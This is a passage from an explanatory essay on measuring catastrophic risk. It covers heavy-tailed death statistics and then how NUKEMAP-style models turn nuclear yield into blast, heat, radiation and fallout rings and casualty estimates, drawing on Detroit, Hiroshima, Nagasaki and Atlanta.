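| 100,000 | Once in 1,000 years | 100 |
| 1 million | Once in 10,000 years | 100 |
| Total | | 500 |

The true average is 500 deaths a year. A typical 50-year record contains fifty events of the smallest size, five of the next size up and none of the larger ones. Those events kill 10,000 people, an average of 200 a year, which is 40 percent of the true average.

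A 50-year record has a 57 percent chance of containing no event of the three largest sizes. Even a record with one event that kills 10,000 people averages only 400 deaths a year. About six records in seven fall below the true average. The rest may be far above it, because a single event that kills 100,000 people raises the 50-year average to 2,200 deaths a year.

A longer record helps less than one might hope. A 500-year record usually includes about the right number of events that kill 10,000 people, and the average rises to 300. A historian who compared the two records might conclude that the hazard was getting worse, when the average had risen only because the record was longer. Madhav and colleagues had the same problem with Ebola-like outbreaks.

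The total in the table also depends on where the table stops. Each further row, ten times deadlier and ten times rarer, would add 100 deaths a year. If the rows went on forever, the average would be infinite. The table stops at events that kill about a billion people because the next row would exceed the world's population, so the total is 800 deaths a year.

Boslough explains that asteroids follow this kind of pattern, a power law, across 13 orders of magnitude in energy. When asteroids collide and shatter, the fragments have more total surface area than the originals, so they collide more often and shatter again, which leaves many small objects for every large one. Objects a few metres across explode in the atmosphere several times a year, and one the size of the Chelyabinsk asteroid arrives about every 50 years.

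Nobody can count future wars the way astronomers can count asteroids before they hit. In 2016, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, specialists in the statistics of extreme events, published an analysis of deaths in wars over the past 2,000 years. They used the world's population as the upper limit on deaths and found that the true average death toll of large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average. They also found no trend in the gaps between large wars, so the absence of a world war since 1945 is not good evidence that such wars have become rarer.

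In 2020 they reported that deaths in epidemics also have an extremely heavy tail, based on 72 major outbreaks. The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed their data the following year and argued that the evidence was inconclusive, because a lognormal distribution, whose average is finite even without an upper limit, could produce data that look just the same. Seventy-two outbreaks are too few to decide between the two distributions, which can have very different averages because they differ most for epidemics larger than any on record.

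### One disaster or a million separate deaths

Even an accurate average treats one event that kills a million people as equal to a million accidents that kill one person each. Many people feel that the single disaster is worse. Some analysts express this by giving an accident with N deaths a social cost of N^α, where α is greater than 1.

Small changes in α, the exponent applied to the number of deaths in an accident, have large effects. With α at 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 single deaths, and with α at 2 it counts as much as a million. A government that set α at 2 would rather prevent that one accident than save 900,000 people who would die one at a time. Critics of such weights argue that officials with a fixed budget ought to save as many lives as they can, which means setting α at 1.

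Drawing on several empirical studies, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based only on the number of deaths can describe an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents also signal future trouble. A train crash that kills 50 people may change little if everyone understands how trains crash. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it caused alarm around the world because it suggested that reactors were more dangerous than people had believed.

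Their argument explains why public reaction does not follow the death toll. It is less clear that a signal makes an accident worse. If Three Mile Island revealed that meltdowns were more likely than the NRC had thought, the danger was already there, and the warning gave engineers a chance to reduce it. The reaction has real costs, such as closed plants and abandoned projects, but a planner can estimate them separately for each kind of accident, and no value of α would capture them.

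Knock-on losses are a stronger reason to treat large disasters differently. Hospitals, farms and government keep working when a million deaths are spread across a country and over a decade, but they may not when a million people die in one city in one day. Boslough thinks the famines, migrations and wars that can follow a large disaster may outweigh the direct losses.

Those consequences belong in the death toll when an analyst can estimate them. Suppose a disaster kills a million people directly and has a one in ten chance of causing a famine that kills 20 million more. Its average toll is 3 million, without any special weight for size. Adding famine to the rough calculation for a war between the United States and Russia likewise raised the expected deaths about eightfold. Using α instead would hide a guess about famine in an exponent. But the collapse of a government or an economy also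 harms survivors, and even a careful count of deaths leaves that harm out.

### Extinction

The average is least informative about events that could kill everyone. Suppose an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits once every 100 million years and kills all 8 billion people. It adds 80 deaths a year to the average. If it killed 99 percent of them and left 80 million survivors, it would add 79.2. The two results differ by less than one death a year, although only the first is human extinction.

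The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another million years of humanity would bring 130 trillion births. If an impact that causes extinction happens once every 100 million years on average, counting those births gives 1.3 million lost lives a year, compared with 80 if only people alive at the time count. Both figures use the same impact rate, but the larger one includes people who do not yet exist and depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

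Boslough considers the more extreme position that humanity has infinite value. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is infinity, so every hazard that could cause extinction would have the same infinite risk. It would then be impossible to rank these hazards or decide how much to spend. He calls this a "global catastrophe singularity" and asks whether it would be worth wrecking the economy to prevent something that will almost certainly not happen in the foreseeable future.

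### Why analysts still use the average

Boslough calls average deaths per year "both flawed and confusing" and says it may not be the best way to measure risk. He uses it anyway because measuring risk in money, the obvious alternative, has worse problems.

He describes a rough calculation by the British astronomer Martin Rees, who concluded that the world should spend $1 billion a year on reducing the asteroid risk. Rees assumed an impact every few million years that kills a billion people. He valued each life at several million dollars and added ten years of world output, at $100 trillion a year, for the recovery. With an interval of 4 million years and $3 million per life, the sum works out as follows:

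(1 billion × $3 million + 10 × $100 trillion) ÷ 4 million = $1 billion a year

Three quarters of that comes from the value of the lives, and governments often pay far less to save one. Boslough notes that in 2014 the European Union rescued 100,000 migrants in the Mediterranean for about $120 million, or roughly $1,200 each, and then cut the funding. At that price, the lives in Rees's example would justify spending only about $300,000 a year, and nearly all the case for spending would rest on lost output. Counting deaths avoids having to choose a price for a life.

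The average has also been useful in practice. Chapman and Morrison's estimate was very uncertain, but the advice to find the largest asteroids first would have been the same at the top of their range. The case would have been much weaker only at the bottom, where the largest asteroids would kill about as many people a year as tsunamis caused by smaller ones.

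## How yield becomes rings on a map

Blast maps start from a weapon's yield rather than an average death toll. Each ring marks the distance at which one effect falls to a chosen level, such as 5 psi of overpressure.

Overpressure falls smoothly with distance, so a house just outside the ring suffers almost the same blast as one just inside. The pressure chosen for the ring matters far more. For a 1 Mt airburst, *The Effects of Nuclear War* puts the 1 psi ring at 18.6 km, where the blast still damages buildings and sends glass flying. For a 1 Mt explosion on the ground, NUKEMAP puts the 20 psi ring at 2.18 km, according to results on Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. The first ring covers about 1,090 square kilometres and the second about 15, so a "radius of destruction" means little without a stated pressure.

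### The cube-root rule

The distance at which a blast wave falls to a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield:

distance = (distance for 1 kt) × W^(1/3), with the yield W in kilotons

The cube root appears because the blast spreads through a volume of air. To produce the same pressure twice as far away, the explosion has to push on eight times as much air, which takes eight times the energy. *Chapter III Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts* of Glasstone and Dolan's 1977 handbook reports that full-scale tests confirmed the rule for yields up to the megaton range.

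The radius of a blast ring grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area inside it grows with the yield to the power 2/3. Chapman and Morrison used this rule for asteroids. If the 20 psi ring of a 1 Mt ground explosion has a radius of 2.18 km and an area of 14.9 square kilometres, the ring of an 8 Mt explosion has twice the radius, 4.36 km, and four times the area, about 60 square kilometres.

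Eight 1 Mt bombs, spaced so that their rings did not overlap, would cover 119 square kilometres, twice as much as the single 8 Mt bomb. A larger share of the 8 Mt bomb's energy goes into the air high above the city and into the area around the centre, where the pressure is already far more than enough to destroy the buildings.

The rule also means that small errors in the yield have little effect on the rings. A yield 20 percent higher moves a blast ring out by only 6 percent. Raising the estimate for the Hiroshima bomb from 15 to 16 kt moves its rings out by about 2 percent.

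### Hiroshima equivalents

An 8 Mt explosion releases about 530 times the energy of the 15 kt Hiroshima bomb, so a newspaper might describe it as "500 Hiroshimas". The cube root of 530 is about 8, so each blast ring would reach about 8 times as far as the same ring at Hiroshima and cover about 66 times the area. A reader who imagines 500 ruined Hiroshimas side by side would overestimate the area about eightfold.

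| Yield | Energy, in Hiroshimas | Radius of a blast ring | Area inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 Mt | 67 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 8 Mt | 530 | 8 times | 66 times |
| 15 Mt (Castle Bravo) | 1,000 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 100 Mt | 6,700 | 19 times | 350 times |

To cover 500 times the area, a bomb would need 500^(3/2), or about 11,000, times the energy. That is about 170 Mt, well above the largest weapon on NUKEMAP's menu.

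*On Meteors and Megatons* (Wellerstein, 2013) objected to such comparisons after reporters described the Chelyabinsk explosion as 20 to 30 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In Wellerstein's experience, even well-educated people have no idea how the effects of 1 kt differ from those of 1 Mt, or how large a city Hiroshima was. He would rather hear how many square miles of windows broke. For writers who must mention a bomb, he suggests finding out what the meteor did on the ground and then naming the yield that would do the same.

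His other example is the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, where measuring the energy in Hiroshimas doesn't help anyone picture the tsunami. The Wikipedia article he quotes put the energy released at the Earth's surface at more than 1,500 Hiroshimas and the total at 550 million, most of which stayed underground.

The phrase "500 Hiroshimas" encourages readers to mistake 500 times the energy for 500 times the destruction. A commenter replied to Wellerstein that a kiloton is only a unit of energy, and that expressing an explosion in kilotons does not mislead anyone about its cause. That is a fair defence of the unit, but it does not correct the mistake about destruction.

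### Fifty square kilometres per megaton

Scientists make this mistake too. In a 2025 article republished by Western University in Canada, the planetary geologist Gordon Osinski discussed 2024 YR4, an asteroid that astronomers had briefly given a 3.1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. He calculated that at 90 metres, the top of its estimated size range, it would release about 9 Mt of energy. He wrote that each megaton "can destroy roughly 50 square kilometres", so the impact could destroy up to 450 square kilometres.

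He multiplied the area by the yield, when he should have multiplied it by the yield to the power 2/3:

50 × 9^(2/3) = 50 × 4.33 = 216 square kilometres

The figure of 450 square kilometres is the area nine separate 1 Mt bombs would destroy. Osinski concluded that his home town of London, Ontario, with an urban area of 232 square kilometres, would be totally destroyed. An area of 450 square kilometres would cover the city almost twice, but the 216 square kilometres destroyed by a single blast would fall slightly short, even if the city were perfectly round and the blast hit its centre. Most of London would still be in ruins, so his description of the asteroid as a "city killer" stands.

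For yields below 1 Mt, the same mistake makes the area too small. Osinski gives the Hiroshima bomb's yield as 0.015 Mt. At 50 square kilometres per megaton, it would have destroyed 0.75 square kilometres, but the two-thirds rule gives about 3 square kilometres.

The figure of 216 is the correct result of the article's calculation, but the calculation is rough. Osinski does not say what blast pressure defines his 50 square kilometres, and the area could be several times larger or smaller depending on what counts as destroyed. An asteroid also does not release its energy in quite the same way as a bomb.

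### Heat and prompt radiation

The cube-root rule applies to blast, not heat. Heat leaves the fireball as light, mostly visible and infrared, and travels outwards in straight lines, so the same energy spreads over an ever larger sphere. Glasstone and Dolan state in *Chapter VII Thermal Radiation and Its Effects* that a square metre of ground 2 miles from an explosion receives a quarter of the heat it would receive at 1 mile, if the air absorbs none of it.

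In perfectly clear air, four times the yield would therefore deliver the same heat at twice the distance. The radius of a burn ring would grow with the square root of the yield, and its area in proportion to the yield, so multiplying by megatons, as Osinski did, would be correct for burns under those conditions.

Air absorbs and scatters some of the heat, and more of it over longer distances. Larger bombs also give off their heat more slowly, in a pulse that lasts about 0.4 seconds at 1 kt and more than 20 seconds at 10 Mt, and a given amount of heat does less damage when it arrives slowly. The radius of a burn ring therefore grows more slowly than the square root of the yield, but still faster than the radius of a blast ring.

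According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1 Mt explosion can cause third-degree burns, which destroy the skin, up to 8 km away. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Section 5.0 Effects of Nuclear Explosions*, an online technical guide, puts the distance for 20 Mt at 40 km, where the blast does little more than break windows. That is five times as far for 20 times the energy. Scaling with the square root of yield, as burns roughly do, would give only 4.5 times the distance, so the two sources must assume somewhat different conditions. Blast distances scale with the cube root, which gives 2.7 times, so the comparison still shows that burn distance grows faster with yield than blast distance does.

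Prompt radiation consists of the gamma rays and neutrons that a bomb gives off in the first minute. Like heat, they spread over a growing sphere, but air stops them much more effectively. Each additional stretch of air removes a similar fraction of what is left, so ten times the yield adds a modest distance to their reach instead of multiplying it. At sea level their effective limit is several kilometres, according to SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a scientific assessment from the 1980s.

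| Effect | How the radius of a ring grows | At 1,000 times the yield |
|---|---|---|
| Blast | Cube root of yield | 10 times as far |
| Heat | Slower than the square root of yield | Less than 32 times as far |
| Prompt radiation | Slowly, because air absorbs it | Still only a few kilometres |

The order of the rings on a map therefore changes with yield. Glasstone and Dolan write in *Chapter VIII Initial Nuclear Radiation* that radiation does harm further away than heat when the yield is only a few kilotons. At 20 kt, an unsheltered person 2 km away could suffer serious burns but would have no observable radiation injury. In a megaton explosion, the radiation ring lies so far inside the others that most people in it would die of blast or burns anyway.

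The size of the radiation ring depends on a bomb's design as well as its yield, because designers can change the share of energy released as prompt radiation. That share is about 3 percent for an ordinary bomb and, according to a medical handbook on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, about 45 percent for an enhanced-radiation warhead, often called a neutron bomb.

### The height of the explosion

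For heat and radiation, height is a matter of geometry. If an effect reaches 1,000 metres in a straight line and the bomb explodes 600 metres up, as at Hiroshima, Pythagoras' theorem gives the radius of the ring on the ground:

√(1,000² − 600²) = 800 metres

An effect that reaches 3,000 metres in a straight line would still extend 2,939 metres along the ground. The height of the burst therefore shrinks the short-range radiation ring considerably but hardly affects the burn rings. When a weapon explodes on the ground, dust, uneven terrain and the thicker air near the surface reduce the heat at a given distance to between half and three quarters of what an airburst would deliver, according to Glasstone and Dolan.

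Blast is more complicated because the wave bounces off the ground. The reflected wave travels through air that the first wave has already heated and compressed, so it catches up and merges with the first wave into a stronger front called the Mach stem. A bomb that explodes at the right height therefore produces a given pressure over a wider area than the same bomb exploded on the ground. If it explodes too high, the wave is too weak to produce that pressure by the time it reaches the ground.

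Each pressure has its own best burst height, the one that gives the widest ring. For 15 kt, it is about 760 metres for 5 psi and about 590 metres for 9 psi. In May 1945, the committee planning the atomic bombings wanted the widest possible 5 psi ring, because that pressure would destroy lightly built Japanese houses. But the Hiroshima bomb exploded at 600 metres, about the best height for 5 psi from a 7 kt bomb. On Restricted Data, Wellerstein guesses that the planners deliberately assumed a low yield. The lower height made the 5 psi ring somewhat smaller but increased the pressure and radiation near the centre.

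The cube-root rule is exact only if the height of the explosion also grows with the cube root of the yield. An 8 Mt bomb would have to explode almost 5 km up to reproduce Hiroshima's blast rings at eight times the radius.

Readers of a ring map should therefore check which height it assumes. NUKEMAP has an option that draws every ring at its largest possible size. Wellerstein warns that this can mislead, because each blast ring is then drawn for a different height and no single explosion would produce them all. A map set to the height that makes the 5 psi ring largest may show no 20 psi ring. The ring is missing because the bomb exploded too high to produce 20 psi anywhere on the ground, not because the bomb is weak.

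### Where NUKEMAP's rings come from

Most of NUKEMAP's equations for heat, radiation and other immediate effects come from *Nuclear Bomb Effects Computer* (Fletcher, Albright and colleagues, 1962), a report the US Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1963. The "computer" was a circular slide rule for 28 effects of nuclear weapons, 13 of them related to blast. The researchers fitted equations to the data in the 1962 edition of the government handbook so that the slide rule could reproduce those data.

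The slide rule gave the pressure for a chosen yield and distance, but drawing a map requires the distance at which the pressure falls to a chosen value, such as 5 psi. The report had equations for that distance at only a few burst heights. In December 2013, Wellerstein replaced the blast equations with data from the graphs in Glasstone and Dolan's 1977 edition, which plot distance against burst height for each pressure. He tried fitting equations to these curves, but the errors were too large, so he sampled points along them and had the program estimate the values in between.

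The first version of the program placed the 90 psi ring for a 1 Mt ground explosion at 4.05 km, outside the 20 psi ring at 2.18 km. This is physically impossible because pressure falls with distance. A reader of Restricted Data noticed the error, and Wellerstein corrected it.

The rings are circles because the model assumes flat, open ground and the same air in every direction. It leaves out hills and buildings, which can shield people behind them from the heat, and layers of air that reflect the blast. It also leaves out humidity and haze, which mainly affect the heat. Glasstone and Dolan explain that fog or cloud below the explosion blocks much of the heat, while cloud above it can reflect more heat down to the ground.

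Wellerstein describes the results as "back-of-the-envelope" and "order of magnitude" estimates, which taken literally means they could be off by a factor of ten. The blast rings are probably more accurate than that, since Glasstone and Dolan's curves draw on full-scale tests and their handbook applies them to cities as well as open ground. But Glasstone and Dolan also warn that the curves describe nearly ideal conditions and that real explosions may differ significantly. Even a moderate error in radius can greatly change the area. If the true 5 psi ring reached only 70 percent as far as the one on the map, it would enclose about half the area.

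Existing official models of nuclear war's effects are also incomplete and out of date, according to a National Academies study for Congress described in *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Daniel, 2025). In *NUKEMAP roadmap*, Wellerstein (2026) announced that he was rebuilding his own model to add data from once-classified handbooks and extend the blast rings down to 0.25 psi.

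### The fallout plume

Fallout is the only effect on the map that is not a circle, and it depends less on yield than the others do. Wellerstein (2013), in *What the NUKEMAP taught me about fallout*, writes that it depends mainly on whether the fireball touches the ground. If it does, radioactive material sticks to heavy soil particles, which start to fall about an hour later and continue for about four days. Otherwise, the material stays high in the cloud and loses most of its radioactivity before it comes down. A 3.8 Mt American airburst in 1956 left almost no local fallout.

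Fallout also depends on the share of the energy that comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, because fission leaves the radioactive debris. The 50 Mt Soviet test got only 3 percent of its energy, or 1.5 Mt, from fission. Castle Bravo got 67 percent of its 15 Mt, or about 10 Mt, from fission. If both had exploded on the ground, Castle Bravo would have produced far more fallout.

NUKEMAP uses a method that Carl Miller, an American fallout researcher, published in 1963. It takes the yield, the fission share and a single wind speed, and produces a smooth plume. Real clouds rise through layers of air where the wind may blow in different directions, so real fallout forms irregular patches. The plume also shows radiation as it would be one hour after the explosion if all the fallout had already landed. Castle Bravo's fallout took many hours to spread, so this pattern would not have existed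 on the ground after one hour.

More realistic models calculate the effect of the wind at each altitude, and they match past tests well. Wellerstein does not use one, partly because the US government does not release its models to outsiders like him, and in 2013 they took minutes to run. He also thinks the crude plume has an advantage because people can see that it is artificial, whereas a simulation's "slickness might engender false confidence".

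His argument is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how visitors interpret the plume, and he has since been working on more advanced fallout models that users could choose between. The argument is also weaker for the rest of the map, because a 5 psi circle is as idealised as Miller's plume, but its thin, exact line along particular streets can look like a measurement.

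## How rings become a death toll

NUKEMAP estimates deaths by counting the people between one pressure ring and the next, assuming that a fixed share of the people in each band die, and adding up the results. Nuclear tests showed fairly well how far each pressure reaches. Estimates of the share who die at each pressure are much less certain and come mostly from one city, Hiroshima.

### Counting people and applying shares

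The population figures come from LandScan Global Population 2011, a database from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It gives the ambient population, the average number of people in each small area over 24 hours. Wellerstein considers this better in many respects than a census, which counts people at home even if they spend the day elsewhere.

But a 24-hour average can be far from the number of people present at a given hour. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports that downtown Detroit in the 1970s had about 15,000 residents and more than 200,000 people during the day. If 200,000 people were there for 40 hours a week and 15,000 for the rest, the ambient population would be about 59,000, which is about four times the nighttime population and less than a third of the weekday afternoon population.

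Wellerstein took the shares of dead and injured from a 1973 manual by the US Defense Civil Preparedness Agency. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reprinted them in its 1979 report.

| Peak overpressure | Killed | Injured | Unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 psi | 98 percent | 2 percent | 0 |
| 5–12 psi | 50 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 2–5 psi | 5 percent | 45 percent | 50 percent |
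| 1–2 psi | 0 | 25 percent | 75 percent |

OTA called these assumptions "relatively conservative". The pressure itself seldom kills, because a human body can withstand about 30 psi. Most blast deaths happen when a building collapses on people, or when the wind throws them against objects or throws objects at them. The toll therefore depends on the building and even on people's posture. Weapons tests suggested that a typical house collapses at about 5 psi. A person in such a house has an even chance of dying at 3.5 psi if standing and at 7 psi if lying down.

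The site's FAQ, which Wellerstein last revised in November 2023, describes the same shares and the same 2011 data as the 2019 version. In February 2026 he called the population data "somewhat out of date". He had loaded newer figures into a database but was holding them back while he tried other ways of calculating deaths, including models of heat and fire that users could choose between. He also planned to show how many of the casualties would be children. As of August 2026, Restricted Data's *Post archives* listed no later post about NUKEMAP. If the population has risen by 20 percent in every part of a city since 2011, the old data make NUKEMAP's death toll a sixth too low.

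### One megaton on Detroit

OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* applies the shares to a 1 Mt ground explosion in Detroit. It assumes that the bomb explodes at night, when most people are at home, and without warning.

| Ring | Distance from the explosion | People | Deaths | Injuries | Unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 psi | 0–2.7 km | 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–12 psi | 2.7–4.3 km | 250,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
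| 2–5 psi | 4.3–7.6 km | 400,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| 1–2 psi | 7.6–11.9 km | 600,000 | 0 | 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Total | | 1,320,000 | 220,000 | 430,000 | 670,000 |

The deaths in each row are the ring's population multiplied by the fraction killed. In the ring from 5 to 12 psi, half of 250,000 people is 125,000, which OTA rounded to 130,000. In the next ring out, 5 percent of 400,000 is 20,000. The report's summary rounds the totals up to a quarter of a million dead and half a million injured.

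The ring from 5 to 12 psi covers only 8 percent of the area on the map but accounts for almost 60 percent of the deaths, so the toll depends heavily on the assumption that half the people there die. If 40 percent died instead, the toll would fall by 25,000. The assumption that 5 percent die in the next ring also matters, because so many people live there. If a quarter of them died, as might happen if most were standing when the bomb exploded, the toll would rise by 80,000.

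Some studies count everyone inside the 5 psi ring as dead, assuming that survivors inside it balance deaths outside it. The NASA researchers who simulated asteroid airbursts did the same with a 4 psi circle. In OTA's Detroit case, about 120,000 people inside the 5 psi ring survive and 20,000 outside it die, so this method gives 320,000 deaths, about 45% more than OTA's 220,000.

The time of day matters more than any of these adjustments. OTA estimated that an attack during working hours would kill 130,000 more people because downtown would be full. This would raise the toll to about 350,000, before subtracting the deaths avoided in the emptier suburbs.

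### Where the shares come from

Wellerstein writes that it is not entirely clear what OTA based its shares on. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, compared them with the shares killed at Hiroshima. He calculated how many people would die if 1 Mt bombs exploded over the centres of the 100 largest American cities, once with OTA's shares and once with the share killed at each pressure at Hiroshima, where about 30 percent of those at 5 psi died. The two totals agreed to within a few percent.

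In practice, NUKEMAP applies Hiroshima's death rates to every bomb. Those rates include deaths from burns, radiation and fire, and deaths that occurred because the city's hospitals were in ruins. Near 15 kt, the model therefore roughly accounts for all of these, even though it calculates only pressure. The error grows as the yield moves away from 15 kt, because the other effects do not grow at the same rate as blast.

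Heat shows this clearly. Blast distances grow as the cube root of the yield W, while the heat at distance *d* grows as W/*d*² in clear air. At the ring for a given pressure, heat therefore grows as:

W ÷ (W^(1/3))² = W^(1/3)

A 1 Mt bomb has 67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so its 5 psi ring receives about four times as much heat, minus what the air absorbs over the longer distance. At Hiroshima that ring received 12 to 13 calories per square centimetre, already about twice the 6.7 that OTA treated as fatal to anyone in direct view of the fireball. The extra heat of a larger bomb therefore matters most further out, where it kills people who would have survived the blast.

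### What the model leaves out

| Missing from the calculation | Effect on NUKEMAP's death toll |
|---|---|
| Extra burns from large bombs | Too low |
| Fires that merge over a large area | Too low for large bombs, by a disputed amount |
| Prompt radiation from very small bombs | Too low |
| Fallout | Too low for explosions on the ground, almost no effect for airbursts |
| Overwhelmed hospitals | Too low |
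| Shielding by buildings in dense cities | Too high |
| Warning and shelter | Too high if people take cover |
| Time of day | Too high or too low |

Burns are the hardest of these to estimate. OTA's calculations of how many people in Detroit would survive the blast and then die of burns ranged from 1,000 to 190,000. Fewer than 1 percent of people might be outdoors or at a window in view of the fireball on a winter night, compared with more than 25 percent on a clear summer weekend afternoon. Haze also shortens the range of burns. A 1 Mt explosion causes second-degree burns up to 10 km away when visibility is 10 miles, but only up to 4.3 km away when it is 2 miles.

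Adding the highest figure to the 220,000 deaths in the table gives 410,000. That total probably counts some people twice, because Hiroshima's death rates already include deaths from burns.

Fallout would add few deaths close to the explosion. Unsheltered people would receive an average of 300 rem in the first hour, a dose that might kill one in ten, over only about a square mile, where the blast would already have killed most people. The larger danger comes later and downwind. With a north-westerly wind, fallout from the Detroit explosion could cause acute radiation sickness among unsheltered people in Cleveland, across Lake Erie.

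More of the injured would die if nobody could treat them. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports that Detroit and its surroundings had 63 hospitals with about 18,000 beds. Even if the bomb damaged none of them, there would be about 24 injured people for every bed. The report put the capacity of the whole United States at 1,000 to 2,000 severe burn cases, and a single weapon could cause more than 10,000. Care in Hiroshima was at least as poor, so the model probably already includes much of this effect.

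Shielding, by contrast, may lead the model to overestimate deaths. Wellerstein warns that this can happen in a dense city centre, where the buildings nearest the explosion take the brunt of the blast and protect those behind them. Researchers have long had the data for a finer calculation. Davis (1968), working for the US Office of Civil Defense, used more than 35,000 case histories from Hiroshima and Nagasaki to derive separate death rates for people in or behind buildings. NUKEMAP gives everyone in a ring the same chance of dying, whether they are in a wooden house or a concrete basement. Wellerstein has added data on how densely each square of the map is built up, which could allow him to distinguish between them.

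### Pressure against fire

Postol thinks the standard method badly underestimates deaths from large bombs because it assumes fire would behave as it did at Hiroshima. A 1 Mt explosion in clear weather could start fires at the same time over about 450 square kilometres, some 40 times the area that burned there. The rising hot air would draw in wind, which would fan the separate fires into one. Postol estimates that air temperatures would exceed the boiling point of water and that carbon monoxide would seep into shelters. To escape, people who survived the blast would have to cross many kilometres of rubble before the fires merged.

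Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, built this argument into a model. The model assumes that everyone more than 2 km inside the edge of the fire dies. In the outermost 2 km, half die and a third are severely injured, roughly as in the burned area of Hiroshima. Outside the fire, the model uses Hiroshima's death and injury rates for each blast pressure.

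The estimated death toll depends heavily on the radius of the fire, which was about 2 km at Hiroshima. If fire grows with yield as blast does, a 1 Mt bomb would burn a circle of 8 km radius. Daugherty and colleagues used this as their minimum, with 12 km as a middle value and 15 km as a maximum, because heat spreads further than blast at high yields.

With a 12 km fire, everyone within 10 km dies, as do half the people between 10 and 12 km. If the population were evenly spread, that would equal the death of everyone within 11 km:

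√(10² + ½ × (12² − 10²)) = 11 km

The 5 psi ring of a 1 Mt airburst reaches 7 km, so by the shortcut, the pressure model's death toll is everyone within 7 km. The fire model's radius is 11 km, so its death toll is about (11 ÷ 7)², or 2.5, times as high.

Daugherty and colleagues used real population data and 1 Mt airbursts over three sets of about 100 American targets: city centres, military factories, and nuclear bases or command posts. The fire model gave 1.5 to 4.1 times as many deaths as the pressure model, with a maximum of 56 million. It gave far fewer injuries, because many people who were injured in the pressure model burned to death in the fire model. Most of the spread comes from the radius, since a 15 km circle has 3.5 times the area of an 8 km one. Postol's own calculation, which assumed that everyone within 12 km would die, gave two to four times the usual death toll.

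OTA had considered mass fires in 1979 and found no basis for estimating how likely they were. Some experts thought American and Soviet cities did not contain enough flammable material for a firestorm. By one estimate, a firestorm needs at least 39 kg per square metre of ground. Hamburg, where Allied bombers started a firestorm in 1943, had 156 kg. A neighbourhood of two-storey brick terraces in the United States had 24 kg, and a typical suburb had 10 kg. The blast wave arrives after most of the heat and might put out some fires, though tests gave contradictory results. OTA expected fires to spread slowly through the flattened centre of Detroit and did not expect a firestorm there.

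Postol answered the point about fuel by citing other researchers' simulations, in which air temperatures rose above the boiling point of water even in a lightly built-up western American city. A fire over such a large area can get that hot even with little fuel at any one spot. But the simulations assumed that everything out to 12 km would be on fire, so they show only how bad such a fire would be, not whether one would start.

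Evidence from the Second World War gives some support to the claim that few people could escape. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 84,000 people in an area of 41 square kilometres. Many more escaped because the streets were passable and the fire took longer to develop. By the estimate Postol uses, the Hiroshima bomb killed a similar number in a burned area of 11 square kilometres with fewer people, though that toll also includes deaths from blast and radiation. For Hamburg, the best-documented firestorm, Postol could not find reliable figures for the share of people in the fire zone who survived.

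The evidence is not enough to tell which model is right, but their estimates differ less for smaller weapons. Rodriguez assumed that a modern attack would use warheads of 300 and 500 kt. At its 5 psi ring, a 300 kt bomb delivers about 2.7 times as much heat as the Hiroshima bomb did at its own, while a 1 Mt bomb delivers about 4 times as much. On a clear day in a city that burns easily, NUKEMAP's toll for a 300 kt bomb is still more likely to be too low than too high.

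### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Of the two nuclear bombs used on cities, the larger killed fewer people. The usual estimates are about 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima by the end of 1945 and about 70,000 at Nagasaki. The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of about 21 kt, 40 percent more than the Hiroshima bomb. By the cube-root rule, its rings were 12 percent wider and covered 25 percent more ground, so with the same density of people it should have killed about 25 percent more.

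The Nagasaki bomb missed its target by about 3 km and exploded over the Urakami valley, an industrial district. Ridges on either side protected much of the rest of the city, including its old centre. Hiroshima lies on a flat river delta, and the bomb there exploded almost over the city's centre.

A map like NUKEMAP's can account for part of the difference, because the model counts fewer people when fewer are near the explosion. The model does not include hills, so it would draw the same circles over both cities and count people behind the ridges as if they stood in the open.

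The number of dead at Hiroshima is uncertain by a factor of about two, partly because nobody knows exactly how many people were in the city that morning. Postol's figure of 70,000 to 80,000 is an older, lower estimate. Every death rate calculated from Hiroshima depends on the uncertain population as well as the uncertain death count.

### A 15 kt bomb in Atlanta

More recent models calculate the effects building by building. In her 2023 University of Georgia doctoral thesis, *Improving Nuclear Disaster Preparedness Through Synoptic Weather Analysis*, Taylor simulated a 15 kt bomb, the size terrorists might build, exploding in downtown Atlanta at ten in the morning. She modeled the fallout for every day of 2019 and picked four days that represented the range of weather.

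A map of simple rings showed thousands of the city's buildings exposed to enough heat to cause burns or mass fires, but in a three-dimensional model, other buildings shaded about half of them. Buildings also gave good protection against fallout. Where the dose outside was over 200 rads, more than 90 percent of buildings kept it below that level for people who had enough warning to reach a basement or an inner room.

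Taylor estimated that 186,000 to 197,000 people would die. Another 32,000 to 47,000 would need immediate care, and all of Georgia would have enough staffed beds for about a quarter of them. A further 454,000 to 1.06 million would need less urgent care. The estimated death toll hardly changed from one day's weather to another, which suggests that most deaths would occur close to the explosion, where the wind makes little difference.

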